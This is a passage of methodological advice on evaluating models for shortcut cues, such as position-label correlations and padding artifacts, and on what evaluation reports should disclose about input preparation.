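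The evaluation should also include a test that breaks the relation between position and label. For the Amazon reviews, only the reversed test revealed how much RoBERTa relied on length. When options change places, the share of changed answers is as important as average accuracy, and repeating the test in the original order shows how many answers change even without reordering. Developers who train their own models should test several copies trained with different random seeds, because one copy may depend on a cue that another does not use.

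Finally, readers need to know how the inputs were prepared, since software can create a correlation that the original data did not have. *Evaluation is All You Need* (2025) found that some open-source evaluation programs place the correct answer at A by default, and that reasoning models scored best on GPQA Diamond when it was there. For multiple-choice tests, the report should therefore give the option order, the labels, the prompt and the scoring method. For other inputs, it should describe any cropping, trimming or resizing, the kind, amount and placement of padding, and whether a mask hides the padding. It should also specify whether any of these steps differed between classes or between training and test data.
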